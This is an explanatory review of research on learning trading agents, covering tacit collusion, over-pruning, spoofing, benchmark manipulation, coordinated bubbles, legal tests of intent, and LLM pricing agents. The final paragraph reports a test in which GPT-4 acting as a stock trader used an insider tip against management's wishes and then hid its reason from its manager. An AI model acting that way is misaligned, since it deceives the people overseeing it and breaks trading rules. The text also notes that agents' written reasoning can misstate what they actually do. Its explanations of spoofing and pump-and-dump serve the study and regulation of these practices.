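Dou and colleagues also prove that price triggers cannot support collusion among fully rational speculators when there is too much noise or too few information-insensitive investors. The second condition is particular to financial markets. With few such investors, the market maker sets the price mainly by inferring information from the orders, so the speculators have to trade in small amounts to protect what they know. Their orders then have little effect on the price compared with the noise, so they can't use it to monitor each other. Consistent with this, the simulated agents didn't punish deviations at either of the two noise levels tested when there were few information-insensitive investors.

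### High noise: over-pruning

Yet the agents also earned profits above the competitive level in markets where price triggers cannot work. The cause is over-pruning, in which an agent permanently drops a good action because of a few unlucky early results.

Suppose an aggressive order earns 5 on average and a cautious one earns 4, and the agent has estimated both correctly. Assume also that later rewards are ignored and the learning rate α is 0.5. The agent places the aggressive order and, by bad luck, loses 1. Its new estimate for that order is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2, which is below its estimate of 4 for the cautious order, so it switches. If exploration has ended, the agent never tries the aggressive order again, and the estimate stays at 2.

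A lucky result, by contrast, distorts the estimate only temporarily. If the aggressive order had brought 11, the estimate would have risen to 8. The agent would have kept placing that order, and two average results of 5 would have brought the estimate down to 6.5 and then to 5.75. The agent corrects an estimate that is too high because it keeps using the action, but it never corrects one that is too low.

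This affects aggressive orders more because they are larger. If the noise trader pushes the price up by a dollar, a speculator buying 8 units loses $8 and one buying 6 loses $6. So aggressive orders are more likely to produce a result bad enough that the agent drops them. Dou and colleagues compare the effect to risk aversion, although nobody programmed the agents to dislike risk.

Once both agents have dropped their aggressive orders, they hold back much as a cartel would, and both earn more. Either could earn still more by trading aggressively, but the estimate of that profit in its own table is too low. Economists call this an experience-based equilibrium, in which each agent's estimates are accurate for the actions it takes but wrong for those it doesn't.

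Over-pruning depends heavily on the learning rate. With α = 0.01, the loss of 1 in the example would lower the estimate only from 5 to 4.94, and only a loss of more than 95 would bring it below 4 in a single step. This is why over-pruning dominates only when the noise is very large compared with what the agents are trying to learn. In the high-noise market, the profit gain was about 0.8 when both agents used a learning rate of 0.1, and about 0.2 when both used 0.001.

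When the researchers forced one speculator to trade aggressively at high noise, it earned more and its rival earned less, as at low noise. This time, however, the rival did not respond, and the deviating agent returned to its usual order. The agents' patience made a difference only at low noise, where agents that gave more weight to future profits colluded more, as one would expect if the threat of punishment sustains collusion.

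In both cases, the speculators' profits came from other investors' losses. At low noise, the two speculators earned about 54 each, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. At high noise, the speculators again earned about 54 each, but the information-insensitive investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

Competition should erode profits from over-pruning more easily than profits from price triggers, because a firm with a better algorithm can exploit the others. When one agent in the high-noise market had a learning rate of 0.001 and the other 0.1, the agent with the lower rate had a profit gain of about 1.2, more than its share of a perfect cartel, and the other's was about 0.1. That advantage should lead every firm to improve its algorithm until most of the extra profit is gone, but when Dou and colleagues let the agents choose their own learning rates, the agents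 could settle on high ones, which kept profits up. That result depends on agents adjusting their rates by trial and error in the same closed market, and a firm's engineers might notice the benefit of a lower rate sooner.

### Market makers

Market makers can collude more simply, by keeping their spreads wide. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo studied Q-learning market makers that face some customers with better information than their own. The economist Hao Yang, discussing Dou and colleagues' work at a workshop, summarised this study as finding that the market makers do not undercut each other's prices. He thinks this reflects the same preference for safe choices as over-pruning does. A market maker that undercuts its rival wins more trades, but the profit on each is uncertain.

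Álvaro Cartea and co-authors also found that market-making algorithms can collude tacitly. According to Lillo and Macrì's summary, whether they do depends on the tick size. A market's rules set the tick size, so its operator or supervisor may be able to influence how easily algorithms collude. Lillo and Macrì also review a study in which market makers using deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, kept their spreads above the competitive level.

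By contrast, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making: Competition without Collusion*, found no evidence of collusion. They trained one profit-seeking market maker, A, by itself, and then trained another, B1, against it. When the two traded in the same market, they quoted different prices and built up different inventories. B1 took 63% of the trades and earned about 275, while A earned about 193. Their combined profit of 467 was less than the 506 that A had earned alone. The researchers suggest that the agents probably did not collude because the asset's price in the simulation follows a random path that the agents cannot influence.

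Other features of the experiment may also explain why the agents didn't collude. A's policy was frozen while B1 learned, so the two never adjusted to each other. Each agent could observe only the asset's price, the time, and its own inventory and cash. It couldn't see its rival's quotes, and those quotes didn't affect the price. Dou and colleagues' speculators stopped colluding when they could no longer see the last price, and these market makers never had comparable information to react to. The experiment is good evidence that collusion isn't automatic, but it provides little evidence about market makers who learn together and can see each other's quotes, as they can in most electronic markets.

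The profit-seeking agents may also not have been competing as hard as they could. Wang and colleagues trained another agent, B2, whose only goal was to reduce its rival's profit. Against B1, B2 quoted much closer to the asset's price and earned about 234, while a second copy of B1 earned about 223 in the same position. The difference is small compared with the variation between test runs, but it suggests that when two copies of B1 traded against each other, an agent in either position could have undercut the other without earning less.

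### Selling against a rival

Collusion can also arise between traders who only want to sell their shares. In an optimal-execution game, two agents must each sell a large holding by a deadline, and every sale lowers the price for both. If one agent expects the other to sell steadily, it gains by selling early, before the price has fallen. If both rush, the price falls sooner and both lose.

Lillo and Macrì gave two agents 100 shares each, priced at $10, to sell in ten steps. They show that the best joint plan is for each to sell ten shares a step. The gain from coordinating can be calculated for a closely related version of the game that uses Koulouris and Campajola's price effects. If both agents sell evenly, each receives $13 less than if it had sold everything at the starting price. If each instead commits to the schedule that is best for itself given the other's, it sells about 22 shares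 in the first step and a fifth fewer in each step than in the one before, and it receives about $14.14 less.

Lillo and Macrì's agents used a form of deep Q-learning and could observe the time, their own remaining shares and the last price. Their costs ended up below those of the competitive schedule and close to those of the best joint plan, even when the researchers trained them at one level of price volatility and tested them at another. Lillo and Macrì say only that the outcome "might be compatible with" tacit collusion.

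In October 2026, Koulouris and Campajola looked for the missing punishment. They used proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts an agent's policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, and let each agent observe the history of prices and of its own trades during the sale. They trained ten pairs of agents for 40,000 sales each. In every pair, both agents' costs were lower than in the competitive benchmark but higher than under the best joint plan.

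To look for a way to cheat, the researchers trained a new agent against an opponent fixed to the average schedule that the original agents had learned. The new agent found a more profitable schedule. The researchers then forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that schedule and let both original agents carry on as they had learned. The rival sold more in steps two to five, while the deviating agent still had shares to sell.

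Whether this deters cheating depends on three costs. C_B is the agent's usual cost, C_0 is its cost when it cheats and the rival doesn't respond, and C_R is its cost when it cheats and the rival responds. The gain from cheating is G = C_B − C_0, and the loss from punishment is H = C_R − C_0. The agent gains nothing by cheating if H is at least as large as G. Suppose the usual cost is $13.50, cheating would lower it to $13.40, and the rival's response raises it to $13.55. Then G is 10 cents and H is 15 cents, so the agent would have done better not to cheat. In the experiment, H was greater than G in all 10,000 cases tested.

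Punishing cost the rival almost nothing on average. But the researchers found other schedules that would have earned it more and hurt the deviating agent less, so it was not simply adapting in the most profitable way. During training, such deviations became more common until about the 18,000th sale and then rarer, as one would expect if the agents were learning that deviating is unprofitable.

These results are among the clearest in the field, but the test conditions were favourable. Prices had almost no random movement, so each agent could detect tiny changes in its rival's selling. The punishments amounted to less than about a tenth of a share per step, whereas an even schedule sells ten shares per step. The researchers tested only one deviation, in the first step, and list stronger noise and more agents as future work. Given what Dou and colleagues found about noise, punishments this small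 might well disappear in a realistic market.

### Collusion or incomplete learning?

Critics argue that much of what looks like collusion is a failure to learn. Suppose the two speculators in the earlier example have no memory, so they cannot punish each other. Each buys 8 units and earns $6.40. By chance, both try 6 units in the same period, and each earns $7.20. Each agent's table attributes the gain to that agent's own smaller order, although it came from both of them buying less. If α is large enough, both may now stay at 6, but only while neither tries anything else. As soon as one tries 8 again, it earns $8 and switches back, and the other soon follows.

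Several studies support the view that apparent collusion can result from imperfect learning. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) found that agents in a simulated electricity market punished deviations, but suspected that the apparent collusion came from poor exploration and from the starting values. With Nikolay Tchakarov (2024), they found this problem in simple Q-learning agents but not in more sophisticated ones. Lillo and Macrì describe another study in which high prices appeared even when the agents had no memory and gave little weight to the future. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel (2022) examined how the Q-learning algorithm behind the claims of collusion works, and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

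John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2022) traced the problem to how agents update their estimates of what each action earns. If a Q-learning agent also works out what the actions it did not take would have earned, it can correct an estimate that is too low without trying the action again. Asker and colleagues found that this brought prices down to competitive levels when agents cared only about immediate profit, whereas ordinary updating could leave them far higher. Dou and colleagues reply that such an agent needs an accurate model of the market, which is hard to build. That is true, but a trading firm usually has some estimate of how its orders move prices, so real agents may fall somewhere between those that learn only from the actions they take and those that can accurately work out what the others would have earned.

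The critics are largely right about over-pruning. Dou and colleagues call it collusion through "artificial stupidity", and it shrinks when the agents learn more accurately. The criticism is weaker for price triggers. At low noise, profits fell to the competitive level when the agents could no longer observe the last price, which a simple failure to explore would not explain. Koulouris and Campajola also checked that their agents had tried trades on both sides of the competitive quantity at every step where they had a choice. They found that the agents' joint costs had repeatedly come close to the competitive benchmark during training, so the agents had experienced something like competition before moving away from it.

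Koulouris and Campajola also describe an experiment that discouraged retaliation. They report that Karthik Sivachandran and Rohan Paleja (2026) trained pricing agents with a penalty for changing their behaviour in response to past events, and with artificial examples in which deviations went unpunished. The agents retaliated less and colluded less. Quentin Bertrand and colleagues (2025) proved mathematically that Q-learning can lead to collusion, but their proof covers a very simple game in which both players share one table of learned values.

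The two explanations overlap, however. In Dou and colleagues' account of how price triggers develop, the agents switch to caution because the entries for cautious orders have hardly changed since early training. So even the more sophisticated form of collusion may begin with an out-of-date estimate. It differs from the simpler form because it then survives a rival's attempt to profit from it.

### Can there be collusion without an agreement?

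The finance writer Aaron Brown argues that collusion without agreement is a contradiction. His view fits everyday usage, since people who collude usually know they are doing it. Competition law has also traditionally looked for an agreement or communication between firms.

Researchers define collusion differently. Dou and colleagues define it by behaviour: the agents must earn more than they would by competing, and each must be able to gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by deviating. Both of their mechanisms, price triggers and over-pruning, meet this definition. The economist Joseph Harrington's definition requires strategies that reward rivals for cooperating and punish them for deviating, so price triggers count and over-pruning does not. Lillo and Macrì's formal definition covers only the plan with the lowest possible joint cost. The agents in Koulouris and Campajola's experiment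 punished deviations but did not reach that plan.

Brown's objection is therefore strongest in cases of over-pruning, where neither agent responds to the other. It would be clearer to say that such agents earn supra-competitive profits (profits above the competitive level) and to keep "collusion" for cases with punishment. But changing the word would not help the other investors, who lose money either way. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy, because better learning would reduce over-pruning but might make price triggers work better.

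### Learning time, number of agents and type of algorithm

The main practical doubt about simulations that run for 20 million periods or more is learning time. Yang asks whether firms really train their algorithms for so long, whether they have enough data to do so, and what happens when conditions vary. Newer methods need less experience. Koulouris and Campajola's agents made 400,000 trades each in training, which is easy for a computer. But if each sale took a day, 40,000 sales would take about 160 years of trading, so a firm would have to do most of the training in a simulator, with simulated rivals rather than the ones its agent would meet in the market. In all three trading experiments described here that examined speculators or sellers in detail, the agents that earned supra-competitive profits were tested with the same partners they had learned alongside.

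At low noise, Dou and colleagues' agents colluded most when the learning rate suited how fast exploration faded, so more training did not always mean more collusion. When exploration faded at the usual speed, the profit gain was about 0.75 at the baseline learning rate of 0.01, but only about 0.4 when both agents used a rate of 0.001. At high noise, how fast exploration faded made little difference.

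Adding competitors should make collusion harder, and at low noise the profit gain did fall as the number of speculators rose from four to nine. At high noise, Dou and colleagues report that the gain rose with the number of speculators. They describe this as consistent with their theory, but their proposition predicts a fall, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it. The execution-game experiments used only two agents.

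The type of algorithm seems to matter less than what the agents can observe. Supra-competitive profits have appeared with Q-learning tables, neural networks and proximal policy optimisation, although Wang and colleagues found no collusion when they used the last of these. Memory has a consistent effect. Dou and colleagues found that a longer history of prices and orders strengthened collusion through price triggers. In an earlier study of execution, from May 2026, Koulouris and Campajola found that agents with access to past prices and their own past trades reached supra-competitive outcomes more often and kept them for longer. Making agents respond more strongly to the current price alone did not have this effect. This is evidence against expecting more sophisticated algorithms to compete simply because they learn better, since a more capable agent is also likely to have a longer memory.

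## Can a trading agent discover market manipulation by itself?

In simulations, a trading agent can discover manipulation by itself if the market contains traders whose reactions it can exploit. Unlike collusion, manipulation doesn't need a partner, because a single agent may profit by moving the price or misleading other traders about it. Several research teams have reported that their agents manipulated a market, but the teams differed greatly in how much of that behaviour they built in.

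### Why a reward for profit can favour manipulation

Spoofing means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Suppose an agent has to buy 1,000 shares and the ask is $10.02. It places a very large sell order slightly above the ask. Other traders take this as a sign that the price will fall and lower the ask to $10.00. The agent then cancels its sell order and buys, saving $20. The sell order earned nothing itself, but Q-learning also counts later rewards, so it credits part of the $20 to that order. Its update formula has no term that marks the order as deceptive.

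A benchmark is a published figure, such as the LIBOR interest rate, that is used to settle payments on contracts. If the benchmark depends on trades in some market, a trader can gain by making losing trades there. For example, a firm might hold a contract that pays $10,000 for every cent the benchmark rises. If the firm loses $3,000 on overpriced purchases to raise the benchmark by a cent, it makes $7,000 overall.

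In a pump-and-dump scheme, a trader buys an asset, drives up its price and sells to the buyers the rise attracts. The classic version relies on false statements, but an agent that can only trade could still carry out the scheme if other traders buy simply because the price has been rising.

### Spoofing

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who builds up holdings of two futures contracts in a rising market. The model is a small grid in which each cell stands for a combination of holdings. The trader moves between cells by buying and selling, and aims to reach the cell with the most contracts. One cell is blocked, which represents a lack of willing sellers. At each step, the trader can make one of four honest trades, make one of four manipulative trades, or do nothing. A manipulative trade can shift the block and open a shorter route.

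When honest and manipulative moves cost the same, a manipulative action was among the best choices in seven of the eight situations. In six of those, it only tied with an honest action. In the other, right beside the block, it was strictly better because it shortened the route to the goal from four steps to two.

The researchers then raised the cost of every manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, with the extra 3.53 representing a fine, and only honest actions remained optimal. The figure of 4.53 can be reconstructed by assuming that the goal yields a reward of 1 in every period once the trader has reached it. At the model's discount factor of 0.95, the goal is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 on arrival. The honest route is worth 0.95⁴ × 20 − (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) = 12.58. The short route is worth 0.95² × 20 − 0.95 = 17.10, minus the cost of its one manipulative step. Manipulation is therefore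 the better choice until that step costs more than 4.52. In the model, every manipulative action incurs the fine. If a supervisor caught only one in ten, the fine would have to be about 35 to have the same effect.

Making manipulation less reliable worked less well than fines. Even when manipulative trades shifted the block only one time in ten, they remained optimal in some situations.

This experiment is weak evidence that an agent can discover spoofing. The researchers supplied both the manipulative actions and their effect on the market. They also used value iteration to calculate the best policy from a full description of the rules, so the trader did not have to learn by trial and error. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation might not be optimal on a different grid.

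Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas (2023) worked out the conditions under which a learning market maker would come to manipulate a limit order book. In their model, the market maker can place limit orders that make its other orders more likely to be filled, which helps it get rid of unwanted inventory. The more inventory risk it tolerates, the more often its best strategy is manipulative. Spoofing is the special case in which the market maker prefers that the manipulative orders are not filled. The researchers compared their conditions with order data from the Nasdaq exchange and concluded that an algorithm could learn to manipulate the book there. Their comparison is not evidence that any algorithm on Nasdaq has done so.

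### A genetic algorithm that started a trend

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, let his agent buy one share, sell one share or do nothing at each of 800 moments, and gave it no manipulative actions. The agent learned through a genetic algorithm. In each generation, the algorithm scored 10,000 candidate lists of 800 actions by their trading profit, kept the best, and made new ones by combining and randomly altering them. Over 1,500 generations, Mizuta ran the artificial market 15 million times.

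The winning candidate bought heavily at the start, which pushed the price up. The price kept rising after the candidate had almost stopped buying, because the other traders expected the rise to continue. The candidate then sold to them at the higher price. Mizuta calls this "nothing but market manipulation".

For comparison, he ran the same algorithm in a market where the agent's orders had no effect on the price, as in a backtest, where a strategy is tested on recorded prices. The agent then mostly bought, because the price was below the fundamental value, the amount the asset is worth. An agent has to experience its own effect on the price before it can learn to exploit that effect. A firm that trains a model only on recorded prices and then freezes it therefore runs little risk of this kind of discovery. The risk is greater if the agent keeps learning while it trades or trains in a simulator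 that reacts to its orders.

Mizuta also used fundamental value to price any shares left at the end, so the agent couldn't profit just by inflating the price of what it still held. A reward based on market prices lacks this safeguard. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) studies two learning agents: one sets how strongly trades move the price, and the other decides how much to trade. When the two together own some of the asset, a higher price raises the combined value of their portfolios. The paper shows that their learning can then keep the price too high, although they never communicate.

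Mizuta did supply traders who could be manipulated. His 900 other traders each combined the fundamental value, the recent trend and random noise. He drew the weight on the trend at random from between 0 and 100, and the other two weights from between 0 and 1. The average weight on the trend was a hundred times that on the fundamental value, so almost any trader who started a price rise would have had followers.

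The other traders also used the same random numbers in every run, and the agent's list of actions did not depend on anything it observed. The algorithm had therefore found a sequence of trades that worked in one particular market, rather than a strategy it could use on another day. Mizuta ran the whole search only once. He argues correctly that one success shows such a discovery is possible, but one success can't show how likely it is.

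### An agent with holdings tied to a benchmark

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a market whose trades determine a benchmark. One trader, the manipulator, has outside holdings whose value depends on that benchmark. The other traders have no stake in it and follow "zero-intelligence" strategies, which are simple, partly random rules. The manipulator uses either such a rule or a strategy produced by deep reinforcement learning.

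The manipulator earned less from its trades than it would have without manipulating, but gained much more from the benchmark. The traders as a group also earned less from trading, although their total gains rose after counting the manipulator's benchmark profit. Much of the harm could fall on people who hold the opposite side of contracts tied to the benchmark and may never trade in the market itself.

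*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019) had already reported the same pattern of gains and losses when every trader, including the manipulator, used zero-intelligence strategies, so the harm doesn't depend on learning. The later experiment shows that an agent can also learn how to move a benchmark when it profits from doing so. The discovery is modest because the researchers supplied that incentive, but a firm could supply it by accident. A trading agent rewarded for the value of the firm's whole portfolio has a reason to move a benchmark if the portfolio includes contracts tied to it.

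### Agents that plan ahead

Dou, Goldstein and Ji followed their study of collusion with a study of manipulation, which Dou (2026) presents in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. The first study used basic Q-learning, which Goldstein calls "reactive" because the agent responds to outcomes it has already had. The agent takes later rewards into account, but it has no separate way to work out how today's order will change tomorrow's market. The agents in the second study have a way to do this, and Goldstein calls their version of Q-learning AI planning or "coupled" Q-learning.

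An example shows why planning helps with this kind of manipulation. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $102. Two speculators buy 10 units each at an average price of $103, which leaves the price at $104. They have paid $1 more per unit than the asset is worth, so the trade is a mistake if judged by value alone. But trend-followers see that the price has risen by $4 and buy all 20 units from the speculators at an average of $105. The price then falls back to $102. Each speculator has made $20, and the trend-followers have lost $60. The remaining $20 went to the people who originally sold to the speculators. An agent has reason to make the first purchase only if it can connect it with the later sale to the trend-followers.

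The simulated agents behaved in much this way. After the asset's value rose, they bought together and drove the price above that value, then sold together until the price fell back to it. They also did the reverse, pushing the price too low. Goldstein (2026) describes the end of such a bubble as a "crash-like reversal". The reactive agents did not trade this way.

Dou gives two reasons why coordinating on a bubble is harder than ordinary collusion. Once the price is far too high, each speculator does best by selling before the others, so the joint plan tends to break down just when it is about to pay off. In the example, whoever sold first would get more than $105 and the other would get less. Punishment is also weak if a large bubble never forms, presumably because there is then little profit to withhold from a speculator who didn't cooperate. The agents still learned to coordinate without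 communicating, using a more elaborate form of the price-trigger strategies from the collusion study.

The agents learned in a market that favoured bubbles. It contained "positive-feedback investors", who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and its arbitrageurs, traders who would normally bet against a wrong price, had limited capacity to do so. The agents settled on destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong. Economists already knew that bubbles could be profitable in such conditions. As *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) notes, J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann had shown that rational speculators may amplify the moves of positive-feedback traders. The 2026 paper derives a similar result mathematically for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker, a program that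 sets prices by formula. The simulations add evidence that several agents can find the strategy, and coordinate on it, through learning.

### How much did the experimenters build in?

The table ranks the five experiments by how much they left for the agent to find, from most to least.

| Experiment | Manipulative actions | Exploitable traders | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou, with Goldstein and Ji | Not supplied, but the agents could plan | Supplied: positive-feedback investors | Trading profit |
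| Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas | Not supplied as such, only limit orders | Assumed in the model, then compared with Nasdaq data | Market-making profit, with a set tolerance for risk |
| Mizuta | Not supplied | Supplied: almost pure trend-followers | Trading profit |
| Shearer and Rauterberg | Not supplied | Supplied: traders with fixed rules | Supplied: holdings tied to the benchmark |
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Supplied | Built into the grid | Reaching the target holdings |

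The planning study comes first because its outcome was the hardest to predict. The agents had to find the trades, the timing and a way to coordinate, and simpler agents did not arrive at the same behaviour. Mizuta's agent had even simpler actions, but it faced a single market full of trend-followers and could practise millions of times. A ranking by realism would put Cartea and his co-authors first, because only they used market data to check whether the opportunity exists.

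Simulations with built-in exploitable traders show that agents can find a profitable manipulation where one exists. The result has some relevance to real markets, since real people do follow trends and react to large orders. But it doesn't establish how often real markets offer a manipulation that remains profitable after trading costs and with competitors trying to exploit the same traders.

### Intent or effect?

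The legal definition of manipulation determines what a supervisor has to test for, and much of US law depends on intent. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) cites a definition of spoofing as placing bids or offers "with the intent to cancel before execution", and notes that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned the practice. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a general ban on fraud, also requires an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) describes proving such intent as a key challenge for regulators when an algorithm has developed the trading pattern by itself. Mizuta cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino, who concluded that someone who builds a trading program without intending manipulation may escape responsibility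 under US law, which might leave nobody liable.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation puts more weight on effect. Its main ban covers trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold the price at an artificial level. Regulators don't have to prove intent, but a trader can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Intent does matter for criminal penalties, which a companion directive requires for serious, deliberate manipulation.

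Under an intent rule, a supervisor investigating Mizuta's agent would have to find out what the people behind it asked for, which test results they saw, and whether they kept using the agent afterwards. Under an effect rule, the supervisor can examine the agent itself, as Mizuta did when he compared the price with and without his agent and found that it made price swings larger. *The Invisible Handshake* measures overpricing in a similar way, by replaying the same shocks with the price effect of trades switched off.

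A price change alone doesn't show manipulation, because any large buyer raises the price. A tester also needs to know whether the trades would have made sense without their effect on other traders. The tester could, for example, replace the trend-followers with traders who ignore trends, let the agent trade again, and check whether its first purchases are still profitable. The tester could also retrain the agent without the outside holdings as a benchmark.

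For spoofing, the special case that Cartea and his co-authors describe suggests a practical substitute for intent. The tester can check whether the agent's estimated return is higher if its order is not filled. With a Q-table, this means comparing the best entry for the situation after the order is filled with the best entry after it is cancelled. A supervisor could calculate this difference, though a court might not accept it as intent.

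In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, which discusses a paper they wrote with the law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, Azzutti and Stiehl argue that intent and causation may "cease to function" as legal concepts when the trader is an autonomous program whose developers cannot fully explain or predict its behaviour. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* proposes replacing an intent-based test of manipulation with one based on harm. Azzutti and colleagues favour rules that cover a system's whole life, with some measures applying before it trades and others afterwards. Goldstein also thinks the traditional reliance on communication or intent may have to change, and he sees a stronger case for this with manipulation than with collusion because manipulation threatens the stability of prices.

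One reply is that people still make most of the important decisions. Azzutti and Stiehl themselves observe that trading systems mostly combine humans and machines. If a firm sees its agent spoofing in a test and uses it anyway, regulators can investigate that decision, and US courts often treat recklessness as enough in civil fraud cases. The intent rule is weakest when nobody at the firm checked whether the agent manipulates the market. The rule may even discourage firms from checking, which is an argument for requiring them to test. Mizuta similarly suggests requiring the builders of trading programs to prevent manipulation.

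A test based only on harm has a different weakness, because it could catch honest traders. A pension fund that sells a large holding may push the price well below its proper level, and market makers routinely cancel orders when prices change. If such firms risked a penalty whenever the price moved too far, they might trade less, and others would find it harder to buy and sell.

The worry about causation seems easier to answer. A tester can run a simulated market with and without the program and compare the results, even if they don't understand how the program reaches its decisions. But this only shows what the program causes in the simulation, and a firm could reasonably dispute whether traders in the real market would have reacted the same way.

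## Do agents built on language models behave differently?

In simulations, agents built on large language models reach high prices far faster than Q-learning agents, and they need no training in the market where they act. Their behaviour depends heavily on the underlying model and the wording of their instructions. In most tests they did not punish rivals who competed harder, so many of their high prices are not collusion in the strict sense. Most of these experiments involve sellers who set prices, and only a few involve traders.

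### Knowledge, instructions and notes

Unlike a Q-learning agent, a language model enters the market already trained on a vast amount of text, probably including much about pricing and trading. It receives its goal in words and adapts using the price history and notes in its context.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, measured how much this helps. They first made OpenAI's GPT-4 the only seller in a market, without telling it how demand worked. In all three runs, it was close to the most profitable price within 100 periods, whereas Dou and colleagues' Q-learning agents needed at least 20 million periods to settle. The agent settled on the best price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only six when the researchers erased them after every period. It could still see the last 100 periods of sales and profits in the runs without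 notes, so the notes contributed something that the raw history did not.

### A few words in the prompt

In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices but could not send messages, and nothing in its instructions mentioned collusion or said that the rival was a program. The researchers compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. The first repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more.

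Over 21 runs each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits came close to those of a monopolist who owned both firms. With the second, the average profit was 28.6, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, for a profit gain of about 0.55.

Economic theory predicts that sellers who care less about the future will collude less, so the researchers added to the second prompt that early profit is always better than later profit to try to reduce collusion. This failed. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often than before.

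The results also held for a newer model, GPT-5.2. When the researchers gave it the first prompt in February 2026, its average profit was 27.2, which corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.43. Wording had a similar effect in auctions where two bidders valued the item equally and competition should have left them with no profit. Bidders kept 11.5% of the item's value when their prompt stressed that low bids are more profitable, and 0.6% when it stressed that high bids win more often.

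Competition might weaken this effect. When an agent with the first prompt competed against one with the second, both still earned more than the competitive profit, but the second agent charged less and earned more than the first. A firm that compared the prompts' results would therefore have some reason to choose the more competitive prompt.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also reports that results depended on the prompt and the model, in games where agents choose quantities, as traders do when they choose order sizes. The agents tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and described a situation in which both sides could gain.

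### Learned in the market or recalled?

Fish and colleagues traced part of the high prices to the agents' aim of avoiding price wars. They went back to an early point in a finished run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set its price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about as much.

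The agents could hardly have learned this caution from a long series of price wars, since the researchers made the change in periods 2 to 13. It more likely came from training, though nobody can yet trace such a tendency to particular documents. Fish and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned it from academic papers and court cases about collusion. If so, each new case would add to the text that later models learn from.

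Recalled behaviour can still be emergent in the sense used here, because the model learned it and neither the firm nor, as far as anyone knows, the model's developer specified it. A tester can retrain a Q-learning agent under different conditions, because its strategy comes from its experience in the market. A language model may have the tendency before its first trade, so the tester also has to vary the prompt and the model.

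Some strategies do develop through use. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic procedure rewrote the agents' instructions over several rounds. The agents' prices became more stable and their coordination improved, and this carried over to new markets with different demand. The rewritten prompts contained advice such as keeping a steady discount relative to the rival. Because the strategy was in the text, the models' weights did not have to change.

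### Does anyone punish a price cut?

High prices could also come from a habit that has nothing to do with the rival. Fish and colleagues' agents tended to charge less after the rival had charged less, which is indirect evidence of punishment. But a firm that maximises only today's profit will also partly match a rival's price cut, because the cut lowers its own most profitable price.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, used a forced-deviation test to distinguish punishment from an ordinary competitive response. They copied a running market, made one agent cut its price in the copy, and gave both versions the same random numbers, so that any later difference came from the cut. If both firms charge $1.81 and one cuts to $1.63, a rival that also drops to $1.63 scores 1 for matching the full cut. A firm maximising today's profit would follow by only 0.29 to 0.44 of the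 cut, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. To count as punishment, the rival's response has to exceed that share and make the original cut unprofitable.

Tran and Yu tested nine language-model pricing agents without training them or telling them to punish. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, matching a 10% cut almost exactly. But it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues found a stronger result for the same model, but they ran 21 sessions of 300 periods, while Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter and some had not settled when they ended. Tran and Yu also showed that a link between an agent's price and its rival's last price can be misleading as indirect evidence of punishment. The model gpt-oss-20b produced the same link when its goal covered only the current period, which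 gave it no reason to punish.

Their trading experiments used a version of Kyle's market, in which traders with private information hide among noise traders. No language-model trader punished a rival unless its prompt told it to, and the traders earned no more than the competitive profit. But some looked collusive because they ignored how much noise there was. At one noise level, two competing traders would each buy 0.71 units for every dollar by which the asset's value exceeds its average, and two colluding traders would each buy 0.53. If the noise doubles, these figures double to about 1.41 and 1.06. A trader who always buys 0.71 units per dollar therefore matches the competitive amount in the first market but buys less than a cartel member would in the second. The open model Qwen3-8B behaved much like this, while GPT-5.5 traded close to the competitive amount in both quiet and noisy markets.

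The agents' writing was a poor guide to their behaviour, so reading an agent's written reasoning is not a sufficient check for collusion. Several pricing models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When Qwen3-8B traders could message each other, most messages were proposals to act together, yet no trader responded when another deviated. An agent's reports to its manager can also mislead. In 2023 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated firm. The model traded on an insider tip although it knew that management disapproved, then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

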